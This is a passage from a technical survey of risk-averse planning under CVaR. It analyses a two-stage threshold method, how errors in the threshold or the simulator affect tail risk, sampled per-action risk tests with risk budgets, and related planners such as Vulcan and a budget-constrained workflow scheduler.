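| Inventory | 0.02 | 286.2 | 250.4 | 235.6 | 386.5 | 386.9 | 416.4 |
| Betting | 0.02 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 58.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Deep sea treasure | 0.02 | 402.7 | 352.1 | 315.2 | 502.3 | 503.0 | 575.0 |
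| Driving | 0.02 | 167.4 | 164.1 | 120.2 | 210.2 | 211.2 | 316.0 |
| Inventory | 0.2 | 272.5 | 250.1 | 235.6 | 360.7 | 360.3 | 370.5 |
| Betting | 0.2 | 83.0 | 75.6 | 58.3 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 97.4 |
| Deep sea treasure | 0.2 | 349.5 | 340.1 | 315.2 | 422.3 | 422.8 | 453.1 |
| Driving | 0.2 | 134.1 | 132.8 | 120.2 | 172.1 | 171.6 | 217.9 |

The two-stage policy had a lower expected cost than the base policy in seven of the eight cases and the same cost in the other. The 400 in the inventory problem and the 500 in deep sea treasure are arbitrary, so percentages of total cost mean little. A better measure is how much of the gap between the base policy and the risk-neutral policy the second stage closed. At α = 0.02, it closed 71% of the gap in the inventory problem, 58% in deep sea treasure, 7% in driving and none in betting. At α = 0.2, it closed 61%, 27%, 10% and 30%, respectively.

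At α = 0.02, the shop's average profit rose from about 114 with the base policy to about 150 with the two-stage policy, while the risk-neutral policy earned 164. In the worst 2% of episodes, the base and two-stage policies each made an average profit of about 13, while the risk-neutral policy lost an average of 16. Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.02 reduced the base policy's expected profit by about 14 but barely changed the two-stage policy's.

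The betting game shows why there is sometimes nothing to gain. At α = 0.02, the best policy for CVaR is never to bet, so every episode costs 95. With a threshold of 95, the floor is 5, which is all the money the player has, so the rule forbids every bet. At α = 0.2, the base policy does bet, but it usually stops after a jackpot because its total is then safe. The two-stage policy keeps betting with the money above the floor, and its expected cost falls by 7.3.

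In the driving problem, the two-stage policy saved 3.2 minutes at α = 0.02 and 1.4 minutes at α = 0.2, both well outside the sampling error. At α = 0.02, it was still 44 minutes slower on average than the risk-neutral policy, but its worst 2% of trips took about 211 minutes instead of 316. Rigter and colleagues suggest that even small savings could matter to a large operator of autonomous taxis.

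The gains would be much less useful if they came with a higher CVaR. The measured CVaR differed slightly from the base policy's in seven of the eight comparisons, rising in four and falling in three, and no difference was larger than 1.3 standard errors. In histograms of total cost, the two policies have matching upper tails, but the two-stage policy has more low-cost episodes. The CVaR may not be the best achievable, because Hau and colleagues found an error in the game behind the base policy.

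The evidence that the CVaRs match is stronger in some problems than in others. For the inventory problem at α = 0.02, a 95% interval for the change in CVaR runs from about −0.2 to 1.1, which is tiny compared with the reduction of 35.8 in expected cost. For driving, the interval runs from about −3 to 5 minutes, and the expected saving is only 3.2 minutes. The driving data are therefore consistent with no increase in CVaR, but also with an increase larger than the saving.

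The most important missing details concern the threshold. Rigter and colleagues are vague about how many episodes they used to estimate it, don't report its values or their errors, and didn't vary it to see how the results change. A threshold somewhat too high could have raised the CVaR for driving without this being visible in the table, and one too low could have hidden some of the possible savings. The tests do suggest that the estimates in the inventory problem were good enough to do no visible harm.

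The second stage added 5% to the computing time in the betting game, 26% in driving and 31% in deep sea treasure. In the inventory problem it added 147%, raising the time from about 5.5 to 13.5 hours on a desktop processor. The increase was probably smallest in the betting game because the cost so far stays at 0 until the game ends. The risk-neutral policy was much faster to compute. In the betting game it took 35 seconds, compared with an hour and three quarters for the base policy. Most of the computing time therefore goes into minimising CVaR, except in the inventory problem, where the second stage takes longer than the first.

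### Where the method stops working

Rigter attributes the lack of any gain on some Los Angeles routes to the structure of the problem. The planner can improve on the base policy only if some episodes reach a point where a different course of action still guarantees a total cost within the threshold. The driving figures in the table come from one start and one goal, and may be better than those for a typical trip.

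The method is also limited in scale, because keeping the CVaR at its optimum requires exact solutions that cover the entire state space. Rigter finds it unclear how to combine the method with approximate ones such as sample-based search or reinforcement learning, which can't guarantee an optimal CVaR. As a next step, the published paper proposes labelled real-time dynamic programming, an algorithm that concentrates on the states a good policy is likely to visit instead of sweeping through all of them.

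The work of Chatterjee and colleagues suggests that the second stage is easier to scale up. Their planner calculates worst cases in advance and uses them to restrict an ordinary simulation-based search. The search only estimates expected values, but every action it returns is from the allowed set, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the estimates are. They tested the approach on several standard problems.

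One example is a mining robot that doesn't know which of two types of ore it faces. Rewards halve with each step of delay, and the user wants a payoff of at least 5. Guessing the more likely type immediately has an expected payoff of 45, but a wrong guess yields nothing. Using a sensor first yields 25 for certain. The best policy that meets the requirement tries a slow but safe method twice, then uses the sensor if both attempts fail. Its expected payoff is 37, and its minimum is 6.25.

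They also prove that the worst-case values don't have to be exact. When the problem is stated in costs, the planner may replace W with an overestimate. Some safe actions will then fail the test, and expected cost may rise, but any policy that uses only actions that pass still keeps the total within the threshold. If calculating W exactly is too slow, as in a very large problem, a planner could use a cautious bound instead and choose among the allowed actions by search.

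The first stage has no comparable shortcut. The planner needs a base policy that minimises CVaR over the entire problem. If an approximate method finds a worse policy, the second stage keeps the total cost within that policy's VaR. The planner may then lower average costs and keep the guarantee, but end up with a CVaR above the optimum. For such cases, Rigter suggests a risk measure that already takes the expected value into account, as an alternative to a weighted sum.

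## What an error in the threshold costs

In Proposition 3, Rigter and colleagues consider a base policy with the lowest possible CVaR. At any point in an episode, the planner can switch to a policy that guarantees a total cost no higher than the base policy's VaR, and the CVaR stays optimal. The guarantee prevents the switch from making the worst fraction α of episodes worse, and the switch can't improve them because the base policy's CVaR is already the lowest possible.

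In practice, the planner has only an estimate of the VaR, and that estimate may be too high. The base policy may also be suboptimal because of the error that Hau and colleagues found in the game.

### A bound for every threshold

A more general argument, which is not in the paper, covers both problems. Let C be the total cost under the base policy, C′ the total cost when the planner sometimes switches, and t the threshold. Define

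G(t) = t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α

This is the expression whose minimum over t is the CVaR of C. Now imagine running the two policies side by side with the same luck until the planner switches. In an episode without a switch, C′ equals C. In an episode with one, C′ is at most t. So C′ can exceed a figure z ≥ t only if there was no switch, and then C exceeds z as well:

P(C′ > z) ≤ P(C > z) for every z ≥ t

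If t is above the VaR, the expected excess over t can't have risen, so the new CVaR is at most G(t). If t is at or below the VaR, the same reasoning with the VaR in place of t shows that the new CVaR is at most G at the VaR, which is the old CVaR.

The argument requires that a switch guarantee a total of at most t and that the planner follow the base policy until then. It doesn't require the base policy to be optimal, and if it isn't, switching can lower the CVaR. In the example from Hau and colleagues, restated in costs, state 2 costs 90. In state 1, a₁ costs 150 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while a₂ always costs 100. At α = 0.5, a base policy that takes a₁ has a VaR of 90 and a CVaR of 114. With a threshold of 100, which is 10 too high, the planner replaces a₁ with a₂ and the CVaR falls to 100. The bound, G(100), is 120, so it limits how high the CVaR can go but doesn't predict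 its value.

When t is at or below the VaR, the argument also holds for the CVaR at every stricter risk level, but not at looser ones. In the small example, replacing *e* with *d* leaves the CVaR at α = 0.1 unchanged at 10, but raises the CVaR at α = 0.2 from 7.5 to 10. A user who cares about the worst fifth of episodes should therefore not use a threshold for the worst tenth.

### A threshold that is too low

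A threshold that is too low can only hurt expected performance. Suppose the chance of landing in the high-cost place is 0.101, so that the VaR of *e* at α = 0.1 is 10. An estimate from 1,000 runs is 5 almost half the time. When it is, the planner rejects *d*, which raises the average cost by 1.8 without improving CVaR.

If the threshold is lower still, it may rule out every action. At the junction, a threshold of 4.9 rules out even *e*. A small sampling error can cause this, because the safe continuation in Proposition 2 may have a worst-case total exactly equal to the VaR. Algorithm 1 has no instruction for this case. It has already stopped following the base policy, so it would have to choose from an empty set.

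If no action passes, the planner should keep following the base policy until one does. This is safe because the bound already allows for episodes in which the planner never switches. An action may pass later if the next few steps go well.

### A threshold that is too high

If the threshold is above the VaR, the most that CVaR can rise is

G(t) − G(VaR) = ∫ (1 − P(C > z)/α) dz, taken from the VaR to t

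The integrand is the extra CVaR that each further unit of error can add. It is never more than 1, so the CVaR can't rise by more than the error in the threshold. For a smooth distribution, it starts at zero, because the chance of exceeding the VaR is exactly α, and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the VaR. With a threshold that is ε too high, the extra CVaR is therefore at most about

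f(VaR) · ε² / (2α)

where f is the density of total cost. Halving the error cuts this limit to a quarter.

If the total cost is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and α is 0.05, then the VaR is 116.4, the CVaR is 120.6 and the density at the VaR is 0.0103. By the usual formula, a VaR estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.67. A threshold that is one standard error too high adds at most about 0.05 to the CVaR, and two standard errors add at most 0.18. A CVaR estimate from the same runs would have a standard error of 0.78, so the planner couldn't detect either increase.

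The limit is similarly small for driving times with an exponential tail and an average excess of 20 minutes. With 20,000 runs and α = 0.02, the standard error of the threshold is about a minute, and a threshold one minute too high adds at most 1.5 seconds to the CVaR. The threshold would have to be nearly seven minutes too high to add a full minute. The measured CVaRs in the Los Angeles problem are consistent with an increase of several minutes, but if the tail there is at all similar and the threshold came from a comparable number of runs, sampling error in the threshold is an unlikely cause of such an increase.

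Errors can do more harm when the distribution has gaps. P(C > z) is constant across a gap, so the possible harm grows in proportion to ε. Under *c* at α = 0.1, the chance of exceeding any value from 10 up to 20 is 0.09, and each unit of error can add 0.1 to the CVaR. An estimate of 20 instead of 10 therefore raises the limit on CVaR from 19 to 20. In the variant where the expensive place costs 10 or 20, the chance is only 0.05 and each unit can add 0.5. A threshold of 20 then allows a CVaR of 20 instead of 15, and the planner reaches that limit by choosing *c* at the junction.

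Sampling error rarely moves the estimate across a gap of the second kind. For that to happen, more than 100 of 1,000 runs would have to cost 20, about seven standard deviations above the expected 50. In general, a large error in cost is likely only where the chance of exceeding the figure is close to α, and there each unit of error does little harm. With 20,000 runs and α = 0.02, each unit of error adds at most about a tenth of a unit in roughly 97% of samples, for any distribution.

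When z is between the lower and upper VaR, the chance of exceeding it is exactly α, so the loss is zero. The upper VaR is the better target because it allows more actions without worsening CVaR.

A near miss does almost as little harm. If the chance of landing in the high-cost place is 0.099, the VaR of *e* is 5, and a threshold of 10 is too high. The planner then chooses *d*, which raises the CVaR from 9.95 to 10 and lowers the average cost by 1.8. This trade violates the two-stage aim, although few users would object to it.

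### Lower and upper confidence bounds

A planner that must not raise the CVaR should prune with a lower confidence bound on the VaR. A 95% bound keeps the CVaR at or below the base policy's with 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, the 938th-lowest cost is such a bound. In the normal example, it is typically about 115.4.

A planner may also want to promise a user that at most 5% of episodes will cost more than some figure. That figure should be an upper confidence bound on the VaR, because the promise is false if the figure is below the VaR. The 962nd-lowest cost, typically about 117.7, is high enough. The promise also holds for the policy that switches, as long as the figure is at least as high as the threshold.

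So the same set of runs can supply one figure for pruning and another for a promise, and swapping them is a mistake. Pruning at 117.7 could raise the CVaR by about 0.17, and a promise of 115.4 would fail in more than 6% of episodes under the base policy.

The lower bound may not be worth using. Under *e* at α = 0.1, it is 5 in at least 95% of samples of 1,000 runs, so the planner rejects *d* and gives up 1.8 on average without avoiding any loss. For smooth distributions, the lower bound guards against a rise in CVaR that is usually tiny. The ordinary estimate seems a sensible default unless the user can't accept any increase in CVaR.

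Promising a CVaR is harder, because a sample contains little information about the most expensive episodes. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, restate a known upper bound in a readable form:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ (η/α) · b + (1 − η/α) · (sample CVaR at level α − η), where η = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here b is the highest possible total cost and δ is the permitted chance of error. The formula applies when η is less than α. With 20,000 runs, α = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the highest possible cost gets 43% of the weight. In the inventory problem that cost is 605, which means a loss of 205 for a shop that keeps its shelves full while demand falls to zero. The bound would therefore be at least about 480, which is safe but too far above the base policy's measured CVaR of 386.5 to be much use to a shopkeeper.

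### When to switch if the adversary may be wrong

If the adversary's multipliers are wrong, Algorithm 1 can switch at the wrong time or not at all. If a numerical solver returned even 10⁻⁹ instead of 0, the algorithm would keep using the base policy.

The example from Hau and colleagues shows how the error in the game can hide a safe saving. Suppose state 2 also offers a gamble that costs 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the base policy takes a₂ in state 1. At α = 0.5, the true worst case for this policy doubles the probability of state 1 and gives state 2 a multiplier of zero. In the game, the adversary gives state 2 a multiplier of 0.8. The base policy takes the sure cost of 90 there, and Algorithm 1 never switches. The upper VaR is 100, so the gamble passes the permission test. Taking the gamble lowers the average total cost from 95 to 75 and leaves the CVaR at 100.

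The opposite error is a multiplier of zero at a point where no continuation is safe. Algorithm 1 would then drop the base policy without a replacement.

Both problems disappear if the permission rule itself triggers the switch. The CVaR bound above then holds no matter how wrong the multipliers are, because its proof doesn't use them.

Switching at the first opportunity isn't always best. If the threshold is too low, the allowed actions may exclude a base-policy action with a lower average cost. The planner can compare the expected cost with and without switching, and switch only when doing so lowers it.

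### A wrong simulator

Simulating more episodes reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct errors in the model that generates them. Aditri (2026), in *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification*, measured the effect of a wrong model on VaR by fitting a normal distribution to daily returns that came from a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution with the same variance. The VaR estimates used importance sampling.

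| Degrees of freedom of true returns | α | True VaR | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0281 | 0.0252 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.0339 | 0.0283 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0266 | 0.0249 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.0307 | 0.0276 |

Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. With 5 degrees of freedom, the estimate is about 10% too low at α = 0.01 and 17% too low at α = 0.005. The estimate of 0.0283 for α = 0.005 is almost the same as the true VaR at α = 0.01, so losses would exceed it about twice as often as intended.

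The effect on a planner depends on the direction of the error. If the simulator understates the tail, the threshold is too low and pruning is stricter than necessary. The switch still doesn't raise the real CVaR, as long as the worst-case costs are right. But a guarantee based on the same figure would fail, and the base policy may be a poor choice for the real probabilities.

For pruning, a simulator that overstates the tail is more dangerous than one that understates it. In the driving example, if real trips exceed the threshold 1% of the time instead of 2%, the threshold is about 14 minutes too high, and the CVaR could rise by nearly 4 minutes. Rigter and colleagues deliberately made slow traffic more likely in their model, so their threshold could be too high for real roads.

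Learned simulators can get probabilities badly wrong even when individual runs look realistic. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) tested six video-generation models on scenes with known odds, such as dice rolls and balls falling through pegs. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos, 28 differed significantly from the correct distribution. Most models concentrated on too few outcomes, and one always rolled the same number on a die. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that this would hide tail risks when people use such models to test autonomous vehicles. Their evidence on tails is indirect, since they generated only 32 videos per combination, too few to measure an outcome with a probability of 2%.

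Small errors at each step can also add up. Pariente and Indelman show that the gap between two models' distributions of total cost is at most the sum, over all steps, of the expected differences in transition probabilities. They study models that a planner simplifies on purpose to save time, but the mathematics also applies to a simulator that is wrong by accident. Their bound on CVaR has the same form as the one above, with this gap in place of η. Once the gap reaches α, the bound is the highest possible cost.

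At α = 0.02 over ten steps, that happens if the model misplaces 0.1 percentage points of probability at each step. The error measure counts this probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added, so a version that counted it once would allow 0.2 points. Real errors may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in investment, where the effect of a wrong return distribution on CVaR grows as the tail fraction shrinks.

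If the transition probabilities come from data, the planner can estimate how much uncertainty they add to the threshold. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, resample the data many times, refit the model to each new data set and rerun the simulation. In a test with 50 observations per data set, intervals that allowed only for simulation noise contained the true value 61% of the time. Intervals that also allowed for errors in the fitted models contained it 87% of the time and were nearly twice as wide. The test estimated an average, and the intervals would probably be less reliable for a tail figure such as VaR. A planner could calculate a VaR for each refitted model, then prune with a value from the low end of the range and base promises on one from the high end.

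This covers errors in the fitted numbers but not a model with the wrong structure, such as one that treats jams on neighbouring roads as independent. A risk-averse objective isn't a reliable remedy either. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) tested whether CVaR and other cautious objectives, applied to sets of simulators that need little compute and have varied parameters, led to better designs as judged by a more trusted reference. Of 608 cases, 61 improved, 137 got worse and 410 didn't change. The sets contained no structural errors, which may be why caution helped so little. Chow and colleagues described a protection against model errors, but it covers only errors within the adversary's limit.

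Real episodes provide a more direct check. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a small number of real ones to get valid bounds on a robot's real performance. The simulated trials help only if they predict the real results well enough. Checking a tail figure still takes a fairly large number of real trials. If 4% of real drives exceeded a threshold that only 2% should exceed, a test at the usual 5% significance level would need about 400 drives for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

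### Outcomes missing from the worst case

If the model wrongly gives an outcome a probability of zero, the worst-case cost-to-go W leaves it out, and the planner may allow an unsafe action. Simulation won't reveal the mistake, because the simulator never produces that outcome. The adversary in the game won't reveal it either, because it can only multiply probabilities, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

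Models built from records are prone to missing rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 observations. In the Los Angeles problem, the model may not include a jam slower than any recorded on that stretch of freeway.

The bound on CVaR now needs an extra term. Let p be the probability that an episode switches and then exceeds the threshold anyway, and let L be the average excess in those episodes. The CVaR can be higher than the earlier limit by as much as

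p · L / α

Suppose one drive in 1,000 breaks the guarantee, by an average of 30 minutes. That averages 0.03 minutes over all drives, and dividing by α = 0.02 gives 1.5 minutes, which is 60 times the harm from a one-minute sampling error in the threshold.

If the planner gives every physically possible outcome a positive probability, a single extreme outcome, however unlikely, could rule out nearly every action. Someone has to decide which outcomes are too unlikely to count, and that decision can matter more than the number of simulated episodes.

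A planner can also correct for model errors while it operates. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates a learned model's prediction errors from new observations and adjusts the safety calculations to compensate. Without this correction, a filter on actions can be too conservative or, worse, too permissive in unsafe regions.

### Interpolation between stored values

Interpolation has less effect on the threshold. The planner simulates the base policy as it will run it, with the same rounding errors, and adds up the exact costs. Storing too few values of the adversary's budget can therefore make the base policy worse, but it doesn't bias the estimate of that policy's VaR.

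A planner that calculates the distribution of total cost on a grid lacks this advantage. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that, even with exact probabilities, a grid can shift the CVaR by up to the number of steps times the spacing. With a spacing of 4 and the 10 stages of the inventory problem, the limit is 40, more than the 35.8 that the second stage saved on average at α = 0.02. The actual error would usually be much smaller, since it reaches the limit only if every rounding shifts the total in the same direction.

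In the second stage, if the planner rounds the accumulated cost down to a stored value, it may allow an action that should fail the permission test. The total cost can then exceed the threshold by up to one grid spacing, which affects CVaR as if the threshold were too high by that amount. Rounding up avoids this but may leave no allowed action near the limit, even after a switch. The planner can then take the action with the lowest worst-case cost, which still keeps the exact total within the threshold.

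## Sampling the risk of each action separately

The threshold method simulates one policy before the episode starts and tests every later action against the resulting figure. A planner can instead simulate during the episode, separately for each action it is considering:

1. For each candidate action, simulate n episodes from the current state. Each takes that action first and then follows a fixed continuation policy to the end.
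2. Estimate the action's risk from these episodes. This can be the fraction in which the total cost exceeds a limit, or the VaR or CVaR of the total cost.
3. Drop the actions whose estimated risk is too high, and take the best of the rest.
4. Observe the next state and start again.

Suppose a total cost above 10 counts as a failure in the small example. At the junction, *c* fails 10% of the time, and *d* and *e* never fail. With a limit of 15%, the sampled test allows *c*, which the worst-case check rejects. If *c* had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing 20, even a limit of 0.1% would allow it.

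| | Single threshold with a worst-case check | Sampled test for each action |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner simulates | the base policy, from the start | each candidate action plus a continuation, from the current state |
| How often | once | at every decision |
| Effect of sampling error | moves the limit equally for all actions | can misjudge any single action |
| What else it needs | the worst-case cost-to-go of every state | a continuation policy |
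| Guarantee | after a switch, the total cost stays within the threshold | each estimate is probably close to the true risk |

The estimate measures the combined risk of an action and the policy the simulation follows after it, so a risky policy can make a safe action look dangerous. The planner also may not follow that policy, since it chooses again at the next state.

### How many episodes the tests need

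Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in an estimated probability. If an action fails with probability p, and p̂ is the fraction of n simulated episodes that fail, then

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With m actions, any of the m estimates could be wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances. To keep that sum below δ, the planner needs

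n ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

episodes per action. For 10 actions, an error of at most 0.01 and 95% joint confidence, this is ln(400)/0.0002, or about 30,000 episodes per action and 300,000 per decision. A run with 20 decisions takes 6 million. If all 200 estimates have to be accurate together with 95% confidence, it takes 9 million. The threshold method can make do with something like 20,000 episodes, and the planner can reuse the result every time it executes the policy.

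The number of episodes depends mostly on the precision, ε. With 100 actions it rises only to about 41,000 per action, but halving ε quadruples it. Hoeffding's inequality also overestimates the episodes needed when failures are rare, because it allows for as much variation as in tosses of a fair coin. If p is about 0.05, a normal approximation gives 3,700 episodes per action instead of 30,000.

An action that never fails in simulation needs even fewer episodes. After 528 episodes without a failure, the planner can conclude that p is below 1%, at the same joint confidence for 10 actions. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 53,000 episodes without a failure, and no number of episodes can show that p is zero.

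### Why a limit at each decision doesn't limit the whole run

Suppose a robot makes 20 decisions. Each time, it can take a safe path or a shortcut that has a 5% chance of destroying it. The continuation policy always takes the safe path, and the limit on the probability of failure is 5%.

The shortcut passes the first test, because one shortcut followed by 19 safe paths fails 5% of the time. If the robot survives, the next simulation starts from an intact robot and leaves out the risk already taken, so the shortcut passes again. A robot that takes it all 20 times is destroyed with probability

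1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

This problem can arise even if every estimate is accurate, and sampling error makes it worse. Estimates that are 0.01 too low would let through a shortcut with a 6% risk, and taking 20 of those shortcuts would bring the total risk to 71%.

The planner could divide the 5% equally and allow 0.25% at each decision. This limits the risk of the whole run, but it rules out even one action with a 1% risk when every other step is safe. It also requires much more precise estimates. To estimate the risk of each of 10 actions to within 0.0005, the planner needs 12 million episodes per action by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 79,000 by the normal approximation.

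### Carrying a budget forward

A better solution is to treat the permitted risk as an allowance that the planner uses up. Let δ be the allowance for the rest of the run and r the chance that the next action causes immediate failure. If the run survives, the new allowance is

δ′ = (δ − r) / (1 − r)

which keeps the overall failure probability, r + (1 − r)δ′, equal to δ. The robot starts with 5%, so one shortcut uses the whole allowance and it has to take safe paths from then on. If each shortcut had a 1% risk, it could take five of them, for a total risk of 4.9%. When an action has several possible outcomes, the planner can divide the allowance unequally among them, much as Hau and colleagues do in their recursion for VaR.

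Once the allowance is zero, the planner can only take actions after which it can still rule out failure, which is the same as the worst-case check. Sampling can't enforce a zero allowance, so the planner needs either some way to calculate worst cases or to leave a little of its allowance unused.

A learned quantile function can track money and risk at once. For every state and risk level it stores the best VaR achievable from there, v(s, α), and the action that achieves it. Luo and Delage describe how to act on such a function, using a procedure from later work by Hau and colleagues. Translated into costs and without discounting, it goes like this:

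1. Look up v(start, α) and call it z, the amount left to spend.
2. Take the stored action for the current state and risk level, and subtract its cost from z.
3. In the new state s′, find the smallest β for which v(s′, β) is at most z. This is the lowest chance of overspending that the planner can still achieve. Make β the new risk level and return to step 2.

In the small example at α = 0.1, z starts at 5. At the junction, *e* costs exactly 5, so β is 0 and the planner takes *e*. At the expensive place, the remaining cost is 10, so the total cost is certain to exceed the limit and β is 1.

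This procedure needs no simulation during the episode, but the stored values have to be accurate at every state and risk level. Luo and Delage note that it works with tables but can be difficult with neural networks. Their method therefore tracks the accumulated reward only in training, to choose the risk level for judging each step.

One of their tests used a maze in which the shortest path crosses a square with a highly variable reward. Their method quickly learned the longer, safer path, while ordinary training on CVaR failed to produce a reasonable policy. This is good evidence for the training method, but it doesn't test tracking during execution.

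### Tree search with a limit on failure probability

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes, and runs most of its simulations on the promising branches. It is hard to combine with a limit on failure probability, because the risk allowed in one branch depends on the risk in all the others. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) introduced a way to treat the branches separately.

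The method uses a condition that the planner can check on one history at a time. If every safe history that a policy can produce meets the condition, the policy's overall failure probability is within the limit. The search initially treats all safe histories as acceptable. After following one to the planning horizon, it checks the condition. If the history fails, or if a state has no actions left, the search deletes the preceding action and continues as if that action had never existed.

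The limit can also depend on the expected reward. In one of their examples, an underwater vehicle explores the oceans of Europa, where interesting samples may lie close to obstacles. A low fixed limit keeps the vehicle away from these samples, while a high one lets it take large risks for slightly better samples. Vulcan accepts any limit that rises with expected reward at a constant or decreasing rate.

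The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Vulcan rejects some policies that are safe enough. On problems small enough to solve exactly, this reduced the reward by a few percent on average. But Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore the whole state space, and more than 10 times faster than heuristic search on large problems. It found a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes.

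Vulcan's guarantee differs from that of the sampled tests above because sampling only determines which histories the search explores. But if the search stops early, it won't have followed the less likely outcomes to the horizon, and the limit may not hold for what happens after them. Ayton and Williams also expect the method to do badly on problems with few states, many loops and long horizons.

Vulcan returns only policies that don't choose at random, although a random choice can be better under a risk limit. If the limit is 5% and the only useful action fails 10% of the time, a planner can take that action half the time, which brings the risk down to 5%. In 2020, Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues described a planner that can choose at random in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*. It combines tree search with a learned predictor, and solves a linear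 programme to find action probabilities that keep the estimated risk within the limit. They tested it on problems with around a million states.

### Finishing within a budget and a deadline

*On Time, Within Budget* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that comes close to the basic procedure of simulating each action plus a continuation. It handles workflows in which language models carry out subtasks, some of which can't start until others are finished. The user sets a budget and a deadline. At each step, the planner decides which model to use for each available subtask and how many attempts to run in parallel. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so each extra attempt raises the chance of success by less than the one before.

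The state records the completed subtasks, the money left and the time left. The planner drops any action that costs more than the remaining money or takes longer than the remaining time. It simulates each of the other actions with several simple continuations, each of which uses one model and a fixed number of attempts for everything that follows. An action's score is its estimated chance of finishing the workflow under the best of these continuations. The planner takes the action with the highest score, checks which subtasks succeeded, and plans again.

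The planner maximises the chance of success rather than limiting risk, which also avoids the robot's problem. If the estimates were exact, planning again at each step could never do worse than the best simple continuation, because the planner can always keep that continuation and leaves it only for something at least as good. For sampled estimates, Wang and colleagues prove that, at any one decision, the chosen action's value is with high probability within 2ε of the value of the best evaluated pair of action and continuation.

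In the theorem-proving test, each subtask has 12 options (three pairs of models and four numbers of attempts). With 12 continuations, the planner has to compare 144 pairs of an option and a continuation even when only one subtask is available. Reaching an ε of 0.01 at 95% confidence would take about 43,000 simulations per pair. With five subtasks available, there are about 250,000 possible actions, so the planner has to work from a shortlist.

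Wang and colleagues tested the planner on 103 theorem-proving and 462 programming workflows, drawing outcomes from recorded attempts. It completed more workflows than fixed allocation or simple retrying at every budget, and its advantage was particularly large at the smallest budget, $0.05. When they added errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the success rates that the planner used, enough to turn a rate of 0.5 into 0.2 or 0.8, the completion probability fell by at most about 6 percentage points. Estimates for ranking actions can thus be fairly rough. A test against a fixed limit would probably need more accurate estimates, because an error that affects all the actions equally doesn't change their order but can move them all across the limit.

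They also suggest simulating the complete planner from the start to estimate its chance of success. This would directly estimate the robot's 64% chance of success. About 18,400 simulated runs give an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, but every decision in those runs needs its own simulations. At 300,000 simulations per decision and 20 decisions per run, the total is about 110 billion episodes, so this only works if the tests at each decision take much less computation.

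### Dropping actions when the state is hidden

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the planner can't observe the state directly, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and updates it after each observation. Simulating these updates can be slow, especially with a complicated sensor model. Pariente and Indelman, in their work on accelerated policy evaluation, simulate a simpler sensor model and calculate bounds on the CVaR under the original model.

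Let Y be the total cost in the simple model, and suppose the two models' distribution functions for total cost differ by at most ε. The upper bound is the formula for promising a CVaR again, with ε in place of η. For the lower bound, the planner ignores the worst ε of the simple model's episodes and averages over the next α:

CVaR_α(C) ≥ (1/α) ∫ VaR_γ(Y) dγ, taken from ε to α + ε

This is valid when α + ε is at most 1. The planner can drop an action if its lower bound is higher than another action's upper bound. The same bounds would work with a fixed limit. An action is too risky if its lower bound is above the limit, acceptable if its upper bound is below it, and needs further evaluation with the original model if the limit lies between the two bounds.

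Pariente and Indelman tried this on three robot tasks, comparing a safe and a dangerous sequence of actions in each. At α = 0.5, the bounds separated the two sequences every time, and computing them was about 21, 9 and 8 times faster than with the original sensor model. For a policy that reacts to observations, tested on one task at α = 0.1, it was about 5 times faster. The method is no faster if simulating the robot's movement takes longer than simulating its sensors.

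The speed-ups come with weak guarantees. The estimated ε was between 0.20 and 0.53, so large that some of the upper bounds were simply the highest possible cost. When the planner also estimates the highest possible cost from the sample, the guaranteed confidence is roughly 0.95 × (1 − ε), which is below 50% for the task with the largest ε. The dangerous sequences were also obviously worse than the safe ones. Pariente and Indelman describe the loss in policy performance as negligible, but these experiments measure computing time and whether the bounds separate. They don't compare how well a planner performs with and without elimination.

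### Applying CVaR at every step

Two other recent planners build risk into the value of each action. They rank actions and don't drop those above a limit, but a planner could compare the same values with one. In *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) replace the average over next beliefs with CVaR:

V(b) = min over a of { c(b, a) + CVaR_α of V(b′) }

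Their version also allows discounting. Iterated CVaR is easy to calculate step by step, but it isn't the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose each of 20 steps independently costs 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise costs nothing. At α = 0.1, iterated CVaR is 20, as if every step cost 1, while the CVaR of the total is about 4.6.

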